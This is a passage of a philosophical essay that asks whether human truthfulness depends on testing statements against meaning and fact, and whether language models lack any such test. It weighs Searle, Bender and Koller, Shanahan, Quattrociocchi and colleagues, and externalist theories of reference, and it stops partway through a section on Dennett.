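# Whether Human Truthfulness Depends on Checking One's Statements Against Meaning and Fact

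## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Truthfulness is the habit of reliably saying what is true. Philosophers have long asked what it requires of people, and more recently they have also asked about large language models, computer programs that learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Much of what the models write is correct, but they sometimes produce false statements, which engineers call hallucinations, in the same confident style as true ones. One common explanation is that people can tell the truth because they check what they say against its meaning and the facts, whereas a model only picks likely continuations of text and has no means of checking them.

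Half of that explanation is about people, and it could be wrong about them even if it is right about machines.

### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. People test their statements against meaning and against fact.
2. Their truthfulness depends on that test.
3. A language model selects text by its probability and has no such test.
4. Learning from text alone cannot supply one.
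5. So the gap between people and language models is one of principle, and larger models or more data will not close it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe human judgment as a loop in which people check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and revise. They divide judgment into seven stages, from taking in information to weighing values, and argue that people and models differ at every one. The most relevant difference here is in monitoring, or judging the quality of one's own output. People can notice that they are unsure and hold back, whereas a model, on this account, has no internal signal of doubt and must always produce something. They think scale does not help, because a bigger model only estimates more exactly which text is likely.

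Other writers share step 3. The linguists Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, hold that assertion requires a "veridicality judgment", a judgment about whether something is true, which a model can only mimic. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), the meaning of a model's output cannot matter to the system, so truth is not a criterion for what it produces.

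*Language Without Propositions* (2026) divides the difficulty into two problems. The first is that a model represents words, but nothing in it represents a whole claim that could be true or false. The second is that neither the training text nor the user's message marks which sentences are true. Solving one would not solve the other. But the paper ends by proposing to build whole claims into the model's basic layer, so it evidently treats their absence as a flaw of current designs, which is a much weaker claim than step 5.

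The human side of the contrast has also drawn an objection. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning about fluent text but say that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors compare the wrong things. They argue that the comparison gives the person senses, colleagues, instruments and institutions but leaves out the search tools, users and organisations that surround a model in practice, so part of the gap comes from the set-up. This seems a fair complaint about step 1, because "people check claims against evidence" can describe a laboratory or a court far better than one person talking over breakfast. The objection does not show that a model has its own way to test claims, and Cabitza and Colombo do not say that it has one.

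### What truthfulness asks for

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), traced truthfulness to two virtues, accuracy and sincerity. Accuracy means that "you do the best you can to acquire true beliefs", and sincerity means that what you say reveals what you believe. To show why both are needed, Williams imagined a small society without writing, whose members rely on one another for news of things they cannot see themselves, such as an approaching bear. The others can rely on a lookout only if he both watches carefully and reports honestly.

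A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a hypothetical case in which, every time the lookout shouts "Here comes a bear", an enemy in a bear costume is approaching. All the lookout's experience supports the mistake. The lookout is sincere and has taken every reasonable care, but the shout is false each time. The reviewer uses this to challenge Williams's view of truth. The case also shows that "accuracy" can mean either taking care or getting things right.

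The difference matters a great deal to the five-step argument. If accuracy meant investigating carefully, step 2 would be nearly true by definition, since investigating is a way of testing. It is therefore better to define accuracy as believing what is true and sincerity as saying what one believes. Truthfulness requires both. Step 2 then becomes a claim about how people come to believe what is true, and evidence can count against it.

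Another philosopher, Paul Grice, reached a similar pair of demands by studying conversation. Grice held that people in conversation normally assume each other to be cooperating, and set out rules, or maxims, that this assumption involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the general rule in the group Grice named Quality as "Try to make your contribution one that is true". A course handout from the University of Washington lists two narrower rules under it, which are not to say what you believe to be false and not to say that for which you lack adequate evidence. The rule about belief corresponds to sincerity. The rule about evidence is closer to accuracy, though it requires only that the speaker have evidence. Someone who reports the weather after looking outside five minutes earlier satisfies it without looking again, and perhaps without thinking about it while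 speaking. Grice's maxims therefore support step 1 less than they may seem to. They describe what hearers assume about a speaker, and hearers can assume that the speaker has evidence whether or not the speaker checks each sentence.

### Form and meaning

The argument relies on a distinction between syntactic and semantic properties of sentences. A syntactic property depends only on the form and arrangement of symbols, while a semantic property depends on what the symbols mean or refer to, and therefore on whether the sentence is true.

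A very small formal language makes the difference plain. Its symbols are the letters p and q, the arrow →, and brackets. Two rules fix what counts as a sentence:

- p and q are sentences.
- If A and B are sentences, so is (A → B).

By these rules (p → q) is a sentence and →p) is not. A third rule, for reasoning, allows you to write down B if you have A and (A → B). Everything so far is syntactic, since a clerk who doesn't know what any of the marks stand for could apply all three rules perfectly, and so could a machine.

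We can now let p mean "It is raining" and q mean "The path is wet". The arrow means "if … then", and (A → B) is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Sentences of the language can be true or false only once the symbols have meanings. If A and (A → B) are both true, B must also be true, so the reasoning rule will never take the clerk from true sentences to a false one, even though the clerk knows nothing about rain.

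The clerk cannot find out whether p is true. If p meant "It is snowing" instead of "It is raining", the marks on the page would be the same, but the truth of p might be different. A few sentences, such as (p → p), are true because of their form, whatever p means and whatever the weather. For an ordinary statement of fact like "It is raining", form can guarantee that the statement is true if certain other sentences are, but form alone cannot establish that it is true.

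A sentence's truth conditions are what would have to be so for it to be true. In an example made famous by the logician Alfred Tarski, the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This looks empty only because the sentence and its truth conditions are both stated in English. An English speaker learns something about German from being told that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Both examples mention a string of words and then describe the state of the world that would make it true.

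Knowing a sentence's truth conditions is different from knowing whether they hold. Anyone who understands "It is raining in Lima" knows what would make it true, but most of them could not say whether it is. Step 1 treats checking against meaning and fact as a single test, but grasping the meaning is at most preparation for a test against fact. Philosophers also dispute whether handling symbols by their form could ever amount to grasping their meaning, a question best known from John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment.

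### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

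Suppose the text so far is "It is" and only "raining", "snowing" and "sunny" can follow, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5, the probability of "raining" rises to 87 percent, and as the temperature nears zero, the program picks "raining" every time. The calculation is the same whatever the weather. Step 3 is most persuasive here. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem either. *Language Without Propositions* notes that a temperature of zero makes a model rigid and overconfident, and that a little randomness usually gives better factual results.

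The scores come from a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, a program feeds the network passages of text and adjusts the numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model imitates what people would write. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) explains that asking a base model who first walked on the Moon amounts to asking which words are likely to follow "The first person to walk on the Moon was" in the text that people have produced. The likely words are true in this case, as they often are, and *Truthful AI* (2021) accordingly rates such models "somewhat truthful by default". But GPT-3, a model from 2020, also repeated the popular myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that ordinary pretraining leads to some false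 output even when the training text has no mistakes.

The training objective determines which predictions get credit but leaves open how the network makes them. Representing the facts that a text is about might be one good way to predict the text. The description above therefore doesn't show that nothing in a model keeps track of truth, although Quattrociocchi and his co-authors draw that conclusion when they describe generation as a random walk from word to word. Cabitza and Colombo also object that the random-walk picture is too crude. A simple walk would have fixed odds of passing from one word to another, whereas each of a model's probabilities depends on the whole context and on many layers of internal processing. Finding out whether those layers hold anything like a record of what is true requires measurement.

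Few people use a base model directly. Developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and a program adjusts the network to produce more answers like those they rated highly. The final model still "selects text by its probability" in the sense that it draws tokens from a distribution, but the distribution no longer estimates what people would write. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that predicting text does not make truth a standard that a model's internal states can meet or miss, but that training which selects those states for their contribution to truthful answers can. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors reply, in effect, that such training merely shifts statistical tendencies. Both descriptions could be right, since a shift in tendencies may be a shift towards truth. The AI researcher Owain Evans judged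 GPT-4 and Claude 3, models from 2023 and 2024, more truthful than their own base models. If he is right, somebody did test the answers against fact, but during training and outside the model.

Two later additions bring something like a test closer to the moment when the model answers. One is to have the model write out intermediate steps first. These steps become part of the text so far, so they change the probabilities of what follows. A model asked whether Eisenhower was born before Orwell can write down 1890 and 1903 and use both dates, instead of having to work out the answer in a single pass through the network. Evans thinks an immediate answer usually comes from what people wrote in similar documents, while written reasoning is more likely to determine the answer, though it doesn't always.

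The other addition is tools. Software around the model watches its output for a request, such as a search query or a piece of code, carries it out, and puts the result into the text. Asked whether it is raining in Oslo now, a bare model can give only a likely answer, while a system with access to a weather service can fetch a reading. *Talking About Large Language Models* warned in 2022 that people use one name for both the bare model and the system built around it. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue that tools leave a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". That may be true when a system only adds sources to its answer, but a weather reading can contradict what the model would otherwise have written, and a test must at least be able to do that. Step 3 is a claim about the bare model, so it needs a separate defence before it applies to the system.

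### Three checks on "It is raining"

Suppose that Anna, in her kitchen, says "It is raining". There are three quite different things she might compare her sentence with.

Anna might check her words against her intention by asking whether she said what she meant. If she was talking about the sink and meant to say "It is draining", she has made a slip, and she may hear it and correct herself. Psychologists study this ability as speech monitoring. Grice's theory of meaning explains why intention is the right standard here. When a driver flashes her headlights to tell an oncoming driver that his lights are off, she means this by the flash because she intends him to believe it and to recognise that intention. Anna's intentions determine what she means by her words in the same way.

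She might check whether the sentence fits what she already knows, such as that the forecast was dry, or that the sky was clear when she hung out the washing ten minutes ago.

Or she might look out the window, which is a check against the world. Such a check brings in new evidence from an observation, a measurement, a document or a test run.

A speaker can pass the check against intention and fail both of the others. Suppose Anna hears water drumming on the window and says that it is raining. If she stopped to think, she would remember that the neighbour's sprinkler comes on at this hour, and through the window she could see a sprinkler and a dry street. Her sentence is false, although it came out as she intended. A liar's sentence also comes out as intended. A slip can also produce a true sentence, as when Anna means to say "It was raining", says "is" by mistake, and it happens to be raining.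 Comparing words with intentions ensures that a sentence expresses the speaker's thought, but doesn't test whether the thought is true. So proof that people are good at catching slips of the tongue would support only a small part of step 1.

The checks also differ in how independent they are. An independent check can contradict a statement because it does not just repeat the process that produced it. If Anna believed it was raining because she heard the drumming, listening again will only give her the same answer. Remembering the sprinkler is better because that memory played no part in her first judgment. Looking outside is usually better still, though the case of the lookout and the costumed bear shows that looking can also confirm a falsehood.

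For models, too, one check can be possible without the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model has no such intentions to check its words against. But a reader would still understand the string "It is raining" in the ordinary way, and a weather reading could show that what the reader understood is false.

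### Two readings of "depends"

According to Step 2, people's truthfulness depends on the test. In the strong sense of "depends", people couldn't be truthful without the test. In the weak sense, they would only be less reliable without it, as a writer makes more spelling mistakes without a dictionary.

Ordinary knowledge poses a problem for the strong reading. Evans points out that many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem, but few have gone through the proof. They are sincere and correct, yet they have compared the theorem with, at most, a memory of having read it. Most of what anyone knows about history, geography or medicine is like this. A defender can answer that mathematicians checked the proof and everyone else relies on their work. That is reasonable, but it applies the test to the community instead of the speaker. If speakers may rely on other people's checking, the defender has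 to explain why a model trained on those people's writings may not.

The weak reading is easier to believe, and it predicts that a person who loses a particular check but keeps their other abilities will make false statements more often. The increase could vary a great deal depending on the check and the subject.

The two readings lead to different conclusions about models. Even in the strong sense, step 2 is about people, so step 5 follows only if we add the premise that whatever truthfulness requires in people, it also requires in anything that produces statements. Someone who accepts that premise along with steps 3 and 4 must conclude that models fall short of truthfulness in principle. In the weak sense, the same steps show only that models have a handicap, which better training or outside tools might partly or fully make up for.

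## Philosophical arguments that a text predictor cannot test for truth

Philosophers and linguists have defended both claims made against models, that they have no test for truth and that learning from text alone cannot give them one. The best-known argument on their side predates ChatGPT by about forty years. It is about understanding and concerns truth only indirectly.

### The Chinese room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves this out. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI.

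Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and handing certain characters back. They call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call what he hands back the answers, but he doesn't know this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

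The argument is:

1. A computer running a program only handles symbols by their form.
2. A person could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

The "systems reply" holds that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1980) called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy agreed that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but said that Jekyll might, if the process met certain other conditions. Searle thinks that this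 begs the question, because the only reason to credit the process with understanding is that its answers are good. That is a fair point, but Searle also assumes that a process can't understand anything that the person carrying it out doesn't. A clerk could work through a chess program by hand without knowing that it played chess, and the program might still play very well.

Defenders of the "robot reply" propose putting the computer in a robot with a television camera and working limbs. Searle first remarks that they are conceding his point that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he has no way of knowing this and learns nothing about what the symbols mean.

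The robot is the more interesting case for truthfulness. Suppose the camera sends one pattern of symbols in rain and another in dry weather, and the rules allow Searle to hand out the Chinese for "It is raining" only after the rain pattern. The robot's sentences would then depend on the weather, and the rules would prevent it from saying "It is raining" when the street is dry. If Searle is right, nothing in the robot understands the sentence, yet the sentence has passed a check against the world. To conclude from his argument that a program cannot test for truth, one must also assume that a test counts only if whatever carries it out understands what it is testing. A thermostat compares its setting with the temperature of the room, though Searle is surely right to mock the idea that it has beliefs.

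Nor did Searle think that machines in general cannot understand. He regarded the brain as a machine, and held that anything with the same causal powers could understand as well. (One of the replies he discusses is that a Chinese speaker's nerve cells also follow patterns without understanding them, which is a problem about people.)

### The octopus on the cable

Searle assumed a perfect rule book. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) asked whether a system could learn one from text. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) that match each expression e with a communicative intent i that people use it to convey. To understand e is to recover the right i.

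In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often used to say so. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus must fail here because it doesn't know which things in the world "bear" and "stick" refer to.

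Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot learn meaning because it has only text to learn from. In their view, meaning links words to something outside language, so text alone lacks the information a system would need to learn it, and more text doesn't help. They give a second example from programming. Someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on anything the code does when it runs, and then asks the model to run a program. They call this test ridiculous, which supports their argument because a system that had learned what Java means could pass it.

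As a forecast, the bear attack has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also thought that simple arithmetic was beyond any model trained purely on text. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen soon got correct sums and, with some coaxing, reasonable advice about bears from GPT-3. Bender replied that the story was never meant as a pass-or-fail test and only showed what was missing from the octopus's input. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accordingly describe a stronger octopus that A never finds out, and whose messages still mean nothing to it. Like the Chinese room argument, this version cannot be refuted by any future model, but only because no performance could count against it.

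The more promising objection is that text contains more of meaning than Bender and Koller allow. Part of a word's meaning may lie in its relations to other words. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) gives the example of someone who knows something of what "aardvark" means but couldn't point one out. People born blind are a better test, because they learn how things look largely through language. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), their knowledge of how animals look agrees with sighted people's in most respects but differs on colour. If that is a fair guide, language can convey much of this knowledge without sight, but with gaps. Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a text predictor, since they can also touch, hear and interact with other people.

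Another version of the objection appeals to the origin of text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) agrees that nobody could learn meaning from random marks, but points out that the patterns in ordinary writing reflect how people use words to deal with the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, claiming that the relations among words in text-trained systems come close to what the senses would supply. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), however, argues that anyone who relies on such resemblances must still address a version of the original worry, that a model trained on text represents only text.

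Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, understanding a message is not enough to check whether it is true. They warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. An octopus that had learned English perfectly would still have to take A's word for the bear. An octopus that had learned no meanings could still make a crude check against stored knowledge by detecting that a message clashed with the pattern of earlier ones, for instance if B reported losing the only boat on Monday and sailing in it on Tuesday. Neither octopus could check a message against the world, because neither could leave the sea floor.

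### What "It must be raining" gives away

Giannakidou and Mari address truth directly, starting from grammar. On their account, a speaker can properly assert a plain sentence only if she is "veridically committed" to it, meaning that she knows it or believes it to be true. Less certain speakers can choose weaker forms. "It must be raining" expresses partial commitment, while "It might be raining" expresses almost none, because it only leaves the possibility open.

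It would be odd for Anna to say "It must be raining" while watching the rain through a window, but she could say it naturally in a windowless room when a visitor came in with a wet umbrella. Although "must" sounds emphatic, it signals that the speaker has worked something out and does not know it directly. To choose correctly between "is" and "must be", Anna has to keep some track of how she came by her belief, and her hearers learn from her choice whether she has looked.

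This is good evidence that people's speech responds to the kind of evidence they have, but not yet that they test what they say. When Anna sees rain and says so, the grammar doesn't require her to compare the finished sentence with the weather. People also use the plain form for things they have not seen. Giannakidou and Mari mention a study of social networks they did with a colleague, in which plain assertions overwhelmingly occurred with reported evidence, such as a link or a mention of a source.

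They divide what goes into a veridicality judgment into two kinds. Exogenous evidence relates to reality and includes what the speaker has seen, remembers, or has heard from a reliable source. Endogenous evidence comes from the speaker's own perspective, and includes desires, tastes, ideology and private beliefs. They write the result as

μ(p | C ∩ B)

where p is the statement, C the exogenous content, B the endogenous part, and μ a measure of how likely p is given both. If the speaker considers C reliable, μ is at or near 1.

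The notation is easiest to follow as an ordinary conditional probability. Suppose a neighbour tells Anna that it rained in the night. She trusts him, and it rained in nine out of ten of the situations that fit both his report and her opinion of him, so μ is 0.9 and she may well repeat the news without hedging. Her brother hears the same report (the same C) but thinks the neighbour makes things up (a different B). For him, it rained in only half of the situations that fit, so μ is 0.5 and he should say only that it might have rained.

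Their case against models can now be set out:

1. To assert something, one must make a veridicality judgment.
2. That judgment needs evidence that relates to reality, and it needs the speaker's own perspective.
3. ChatGPT has neither.
4. So ChatGPT asserts nothing and can only mimic the judgment.

They add that it cannot lie either, since a liar must first judge what is true.

The claim that ChatGPT has neither is the weak point. Later in the same paper they grant that it "certainly has content C", in the form of text, and say that what it crucially lacks is B. But they also say that a speaker's feelings have no bearing on plain questions of fact. Someone who hates Russian novels can still report truthfully that Ariadne has read *War and Peace*, though taste does matter to whether the book is a masterpiece. So a lack of tastes can't be why a model is unable to judge whether it is raining.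 Opinions about whom to trust do matter to questions of fact, as they did for Anna and her brother, but training might well supply something that serves the same purpose, because text is full of clues about which sources are reliable. The argument then depends on the remaining objection, that nothing connects the model to the world its sentences are about.

Engineers have partly addressed that charge. Many current systems take in photographs or run a web search before they answer. A photograph of a wet street is exogenous evidence on any reasonable reading of Giannakidou and Mari's definition, and so is a weather report from a reliable service. Bender and Koller say that a system could learn some meaning if its training paired words with something outside language, such as photos or records of whether a listener had understood. They also concede that GitHub's Java code includes tests that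 pair inputs with outputs, though they add that a person would have to equip the model to interpret the tests. Their premise that the system has only form to learn from is false of a model trained on captioned pictures.

Searle's premise still holds for a program that receives pictures, because a picture reaches it as more symbols, just as the robot's camera sent him more Chinese symbols. Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly say that a model that accepts images, audio or video receives ready-made numerical codes and doesn't explore anything with a body. This may matter a good deal for understanding. But a check against the world requires only that a dry street can stop the program from producing the sentence "It is raining", and a dry street can do that through numerical codes.

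### Belief and the ability to go and look

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan asks when we should say that a system believes something. Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. A simple chatbot gives her the same answer, but Bob could also look at a map, ask someone who knows, or debate the matter with friends. Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise them in light of evidence from that world, because this is an essential part of telling truth from falsehood. A bare language model has nothing to check its words against, so it has no beliefs in the full sense, although it contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

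Shanahan's premise is much weaker than the claim that people test what they say. It requires only that Bob be able to check, and he has that ability even if he never opens an atlas. He could answer straight from memory, or be wrong, and the premise would still hold.

Shanahan is also more willing to ascribe belief to larger systems than to the bare model. He finds talk of belief more compelling if the model is part of a system that regularly consults a trustworthy website and corrects its predictions accordingly, though he still stresses how much such a system differs from a person. He says talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic" for an imagined system that makes guesses about an image, checks them, and retrains itself to stop making the false ones. Most image models of 2022 instead relied on fixed statistical links between pictures and words, so a model might say "dog" because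 it had detected a kennel. A robot called SayCan had more direct contact with the world. Its language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge to deal with a spill, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which were currently possible. Shanahan still advised caution, mainly because the language model had learned its words from text rather than among other speakers.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regretted some of his wording and rejected the conclusion some readers had drawn from these arguments, that chatbots are mere predictors and could never believe anything. He was concerned with when the word "belief" is apt. He says its natural use is in a situation where one person asks whether a pot is full of water and another goes over, looks in and reports back. A chatbot that handles only text can't do this. A system gets closer as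 engineers add vision, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, then a body in a real or simulated world, and each addition lessens the need for caution in using the word. Because this is a difference of degree, it doesn't support the idea that people differ in principle from every system built on a language model.

The 2022 paper claims in one sentence that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to whether the word sequences it predicts are true. That doesn't follow from the model's lack of access to the world. A prisoner in a windowless cell can't check anything outside, but he can still tell many true sentences from false ones using what he learned before. Measurements are needed to find out whether anything inside a model does the same.

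### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, while his bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and his co-authors argue that a language model aims to produce text that resembles human writing and has no concern for whether the text is true, so all its output is bullshit, including the true sentences. They therefore object to the word "hallucination", which suggests that the model normally perceives things correctly and sometimes misperceives them, when the same process produces both its true and false statements.

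They distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead people about what he is up to, from soft bullshit, in which he doesn't. They say ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether it has intentions, and they are less definite about that.

The philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan published a critical response, *Cut the Crap*, in 2025. Sarah Fisher's earlier reply, *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (2024), bears more closely on checking. Fisher agrees that a model can bullshit, in the sense that it can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that a model with suitable safeguards need not do this, and that how prone a model is to bullshit depends on how it is made, much as it does with human speakers.

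Fisher's version is more useful because it replaces a general claim about what models are with a question about what a particular system does before it answers. It also shows that "indifference" is ambiguous. A model whose developers have rewarded accurate answers may not care about anything in the ordinary sense while its output still responds to the difference between true and false, just as a bathroom scale responds to weight without caring about it.

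### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the widest-ranging case, part of which is mathematical. They describe a language model's text generation as a random walk on a graph. The points of the graph are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the edges are the possible moves from one token to another. The text so far sets the probability of each move. They conclude that nothing in this process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, since both are drawn from the same distribution.

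The graph alone does not establish the conclusion, because P can depend on the text so far in any way. A device could read a rain gauge, write the reading into the text, and then give "raining" a probability of 99 percent if the gauge is wet and 1 percent if it is dry. Its output would also be a walk on a graph, and it would report the weather accurately. Showing that a language model is different requires showing how it computes P, which the mathematics of walks does not specify.

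The rest of their case consists of the differences at the seven stages of judgment, which they call "fault lines".

| Fault line | What people have | What models have, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social contact | Text, from which they reconstruct meaning indirectly |
| Parsing | A grasp of the whole situation | A string cut into tokens |
| Experience | Memories of events, intuitive physics and psychology, learned concepts | Statistical associations between words |
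| Motivation | Emotions, goals and values | No aims of their own |
| Causality | Causal models and reasoning about what would have happened | Surface correlations |
| Metacognition | A sense of uncertainty, and the option of suspending judgment | No monitoring, and forced output |
| Value | Judgments with real stakes for the person | Predictions without accountability |

A model that reads only a transcript may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, where a listener would hear the threat. A tokenizer may split "therapist" into "the rapist". But some of the fault lines matter much more to truthfulness than others. Badly split words don't prevent a system from getting facts about therapists right, and an umpire with nothing at stake may judge better than a player. Grounding and metacognition bear most directly on truthfulness, because they concern where evidence comes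 from and whether a speaker can detect a lack of it.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also worry about something other than truthfulness. They use the name "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. They say this condition persists even when the system's answers are accurate. Someone could therefore share this worry fully and still think that models reliably produce true statements.

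Their boldest claim is that language models "lack metacognition entirely", so that when a model writes "I'm not sure" the words reflect no inner signal. Unlike Searle's claim, this one is empirical, and experiments can test it. If it is true, a model should express doubt no more often before wrong answers than before right ones, once we allow for how people write about easy and hard topics. Researchers should also find nothing inside the model that predicts its mistakes. Because of the word "entirely", even a modest but repeatable signal would refute the claim, and several teams have looked for one. The fact that a model always has to produce some token doesn't support the claim, since the tokens can spell out "I don't know".

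### Whether the output can be true or false at all

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that a model's sentences can be true or false, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. If a string of words has no meaning, it has no truth conditions, so it cannot be tested for truth. It would not even be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, since nobody would have said anything.

They hold that model output is meaningless because it lacks the intentions that words need to have meaning, and they use ambiguous sentences to argue that words need them. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so by "bat" she must have meant the animal, and her intention must have given the word that meaning. They then extend the point to all words,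 because any string of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using.

They allow the intention to be implicit, as in a child who talks perfectly well but couldn't explain what a word is. Sita needs only to have two separate concepts of a bat, one of which leads her to speak. They say a model has nothing comparable, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind is meant. This is true when the token enters the network. The network's layers then adjust those numbers according to the surrounding words, so by the later layers "bat" is encoded differently in a sentence about cricket than in a sentence about caves. Whether that difference amounts to having two concepts is open to argument, but their reason, as stated, overlooks it.

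The opposing view is that words inherit their reference from the people who used them before. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, contrast two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace its shape, and they have said nothing. In the other, Luke texts it to someone after reading it in a short article, which is all he has ever heard of Peano. Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this. His statement is still about Peano, even though his one real belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, because a chain of use running back through other speakers connects his word to Peano.

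Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, a tradition in the philosophy of language that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. The word still refers to beeches because speakers defer to those who know the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen infer that a model's words can refer even though the model is isolated from the world. Its training text consists of words that already have histories, and the model doesn't need access to those histories any more than a human speaker does. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the outside is a screen of text that he learns to use fluently. They think most of us would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano.

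They do not claim this settles whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. Belonging may take at least a slight, unspoken intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models can have one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that Kripke himself said a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, your word no longer refers to the emperor. They also reply to Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's suggestion that a model's output has derived meaning, somewhat as a photocopy of a book does. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings, they argue, the model would have learned the same numbers and produced the same output. They conclude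 that what the words mean has no influence on the output. But Izzy seems to fail this test too, since the text on his screen would also have been the same. Anyone who is sure that Izzy talks about the world should therefore hesitate to use the test against models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that Izzy at least has concepts and intentions, but that would return the dispute to its starting point.

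This matters much less for truth-testing than one might expect. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They argue that readers give the output "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it, and that this is often a good way to acquire true beliefs. A sentence with ersatz meaning is definite enough to compare with an encyclopedia. Luke's word refers to Peano, yet his sentence is false, so reference does not guarantee truth. To find out that the sentence is false, someone has to look up who proved the theorem, and neither theory of meaning establishes whether a model could do that.

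## Philosophical arguments that human minds have no direct test for truth either

Suppose Luke does look up who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Light from the encyclopedia reaches his eyes, nerve cells pass signals to one another, and he ends up believing that it was Gödel. Neither the proof itself nor the fact that Gödel wrote it entered his head. Several philosophers have concluded from cases like this that people never compare a statement directly with reality. If they are right, people check statements less directly than step 1 of the five-step argument suggests, and a machine might be able to check them in the same indirect way.

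### Brains as syntactic engines

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes a syntactic engine, whose behaviour depends only on the physical form of its inputs, from a semantic engine, which would respond to what its inputs mean. He argues that a brain can't be a semantic engine, because what a nerve cell does next depends on its physical state and not on what that state means. But over a long period evolution can shape brains that nearly always do what a creature that grasped the meaning would do. In *overview of my work in philosophy*, which a blog reposted in 2010, Dennett calls brains "syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines".

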